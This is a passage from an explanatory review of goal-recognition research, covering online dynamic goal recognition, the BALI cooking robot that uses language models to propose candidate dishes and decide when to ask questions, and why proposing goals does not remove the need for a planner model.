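The observer may also receive a new list as circumstances change. Shamir, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *ODGR*, call this online dynamic goal recognition. In their example, an observer tries to identify which town a conference visitor is heading for on a day off, then which attraction in that town, and then which exhibit in a museum there. At each stage, the observer must still choose from a list that someone supplies.

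Speed is the main practical difficulty. A recogniser based on Q-learning took 485 seconds on average to learn how an agent would pursue one new goal. Shamir and colleagues' method took 1.56 seconds because it combined policies it had already learned for three other goals, giving more weight to goals in a similar direction to the new one. On an empty grid with two to four candidate goals, its average F1 score was 0.95, compared with 0.98 for learning each goal from scratch. The researchers expect this approach to fail where the values of actions change abruptly from one place to the next.

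The test suite that Shamir and colleagues published in 2025 changes the list of candidate goals only once in each problem. If a café opens next to the shop, a fast goal recogniser can take it into account within seconds, but only after someone has added it to the list.

### Robots that propose goals and ask questions

In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the list of candidate goals. Their system, BALI, controls a robot that helps someone cook. The person states a preference, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and takes turns with the robot. After each human action, the language model proposes dishes that fit the person's words and actions and removes those that no longer fit. A language model also scores how well each dish fits, and these scores determine the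 robot's beliefs about the goal.

If the robot is too uncertain, it can ask a question. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one dish is certain and highest when all the dishes are equally likely. It asks when

H > C × log n

where n is the number of dishes it is considering and C is the cost of interrupting. C is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. If the robot gives two dishes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, H is 47% of its maximum, log 2, so the robot asks only if C is below 0.47. If the dishes are equally likely, it asks whenever C is below 1.

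The robot chooses a question by estimating how much uncertainty would remain after each possible answer. "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" is a good question if the candidates are oatmeal and a fruit parfait.

The researchers tested BALI on 967 simulated cooking sessions involving 30 recipes. They ran it without a list of recipes, with a list of all 30, and with that list plus 10,000 example action sequences for each recipe. Where they report results for two language models, the table gives those for the smaller one.

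| Version | True dish ranked first | True dish in top three | Unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only, no list | 57% | 90% | 13.4 |
| BALI, no list, no questions | 58% | 98% | 4.9 |
| BALI, no list, with questions | 75% | 99% | 4.1 |
| BALI, list, no questions | 63% | 89% | 1.9 |
| BALI, list, with questions | 64% | 90% | 1.6 |
| BALI, list and examples, no questions | 68% | 94% | 0.1 |
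| BALI, list and examples, with questions | 95% | 98% | 0 |

The dialogue-only system is an earlier version of the method in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025). In the later version, a language model proposes sets of goals from the conversation and compares them in pairs, and the system estimates how often each set would win. This estimate has the same weakness as probabilities over a fixed list, because the best of several wrong sets can still win nearly every comparison.

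Giving BALI the list reduced unnecessary steps more than letting it ask questions did, and giving it the examples nearly eliminated them. Like the labelled journeys in Elhadad and colleagues' experiments, the examples provide information about the planner as well as the goals.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. With questions allowed, BALI ranked the true dish first more often without the list than with it, although a complete list shouldn't make a dish harder to identify. One possible reason is that a loosely worded guess could count as correct in the test without the list, while the test with the list required an exact recipe. Ghose and colleagues also report that, without a list but with questions, the robot's last wrong guess came only 6 to 7% of the way through the task, which is hard to reconcile with its being wrong about a quarter of the time.

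The simulated cooks made no mistakes and prepared familiar dishes, such as pasta, salad and smoothies, which a language model could easily propose. The researchers tested the robot with real people only three times, using volunteers from their own research group. While one volunteer was making a smoothie, the robot started blending when it should have been fetching more ingredients.

### What an answer adds

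When the shop and the chemist's share an entrance, watching someone for longer can't show which errand they are on, but asking them can, because people with different errands will probably give different answers. If people name their errand correctly 95% of the time, the answer "the chemist's" multiplies the odds that they are going to the chemist's by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

A robot can also make a person's actions more informative without asking questions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that guides a person towards situations where different goals require different actions. This can reveal the person's goal faster than passive observation, but it can't distinguish two goals that require the same actions in every situation the robot can create.

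To calculate the factor of 19, the observer has to assume a planner for the walker's answers as well as for the walks. If a walker is embarrassed about a prescription and always says "the shop", the observer's odds will move by a factor of 19 in the wrong direction. Asking again will increase the error if the observer treats the second answer as independent evidence.

Simulations can easily leave out this risk. *PACT* (2026) tests a robot that decides when to ask for clarification, and the simulated person's answers are generated from their hidden intent. Such a test can show whether the robot asks at useful moments, but it provides little evidence about what happens when people are evasive or don't know what they want.

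When BALI chooses a question, it also makes the simplifying assumption that every answer is equally likely. Suppose it gives oatmeal a probability of 0.8 and a parfait and a smoothie 0.1 each. The answer "warm" would then have a probability of 0.8 and would leave oatmeal as the only candidate. Because BALI treats "warm" and "chilled" as equally likely, it estimates that the question will reduce entropy by 0.29, when the correct figure is 0.50. It may therefore choose a less useful question.

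A question can also reintroduce a closed list of options. One of Ghose and colleagues' examples is "Do you want red or white sauce?" Someone who wants only oil and garlic has to reject both options or give a misleading answer.

### Why proposing goals is not enough

A method that proposes goals can add bread to its candidates after the cook heats the oven, which a fixed list can't do. But it can consider a goal only if the proposer suggests it. If each proposal has a probability q of being the true goal, the probability that the true goal never comes up in t steps with N proposals each is

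(1 − q)^(Nt)

Suppose the walker is going to the park and the proposer suggests the park 1% of the time. With two proposals at each of ten steps, the observer has an 82% chance of never considering it. With 50 proposals at each step, the chance is less than 1%. If the proposer has no chance of suggesting the park, the observer will never consider it, however many proposals there are.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' results show a similar effect, in that the choice of proposer mattered less when their algorithm kept more words. With a crude proposer, which completed any tower of letters on the table, the algorithm gave the true word an average probability of 0.115 when it kept two words and 0.160 when it kept 50. With a proposer that concentrated on the latest tower, the averages were 0.163 and 0.176.

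Even with unlimited proposals, the result would still depend on the prior, P(word), which the researchers based on word frequencies. Dividing by Q corrects only for words that the proposer suggests too often. BALI does not make this correction. It uses language models both to propose dishes and to score them, so a dish that the models favour can have an advantage at both stages.

An observer must also decide when to look for new goals. People keep misleading guesses longer than versions of the algorithm that consider many words, which leads Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to suggest that people look for new goals selectively. It would be sensible to look when none of the current goals seems to fit the behaviour, but a wrong goal can fit well, as in the robot-arm experiment with the laptop.

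These systems still assume a planner. Neither proposing more goals nor lengthening a list removes the need for one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume Boltzmann-rational choice with limited planning, and Pattison and Long assume that the agent generally gets closer to its goal. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model generates plausible actions for each candidate goal, and the robot compares them with what the person did. This avoids computing an optimal policy for every goal, but the assumptions about how people act are inside the language model, where they are harder to check. A model trained on human writing may well reproduce people's shared normative assumptions.
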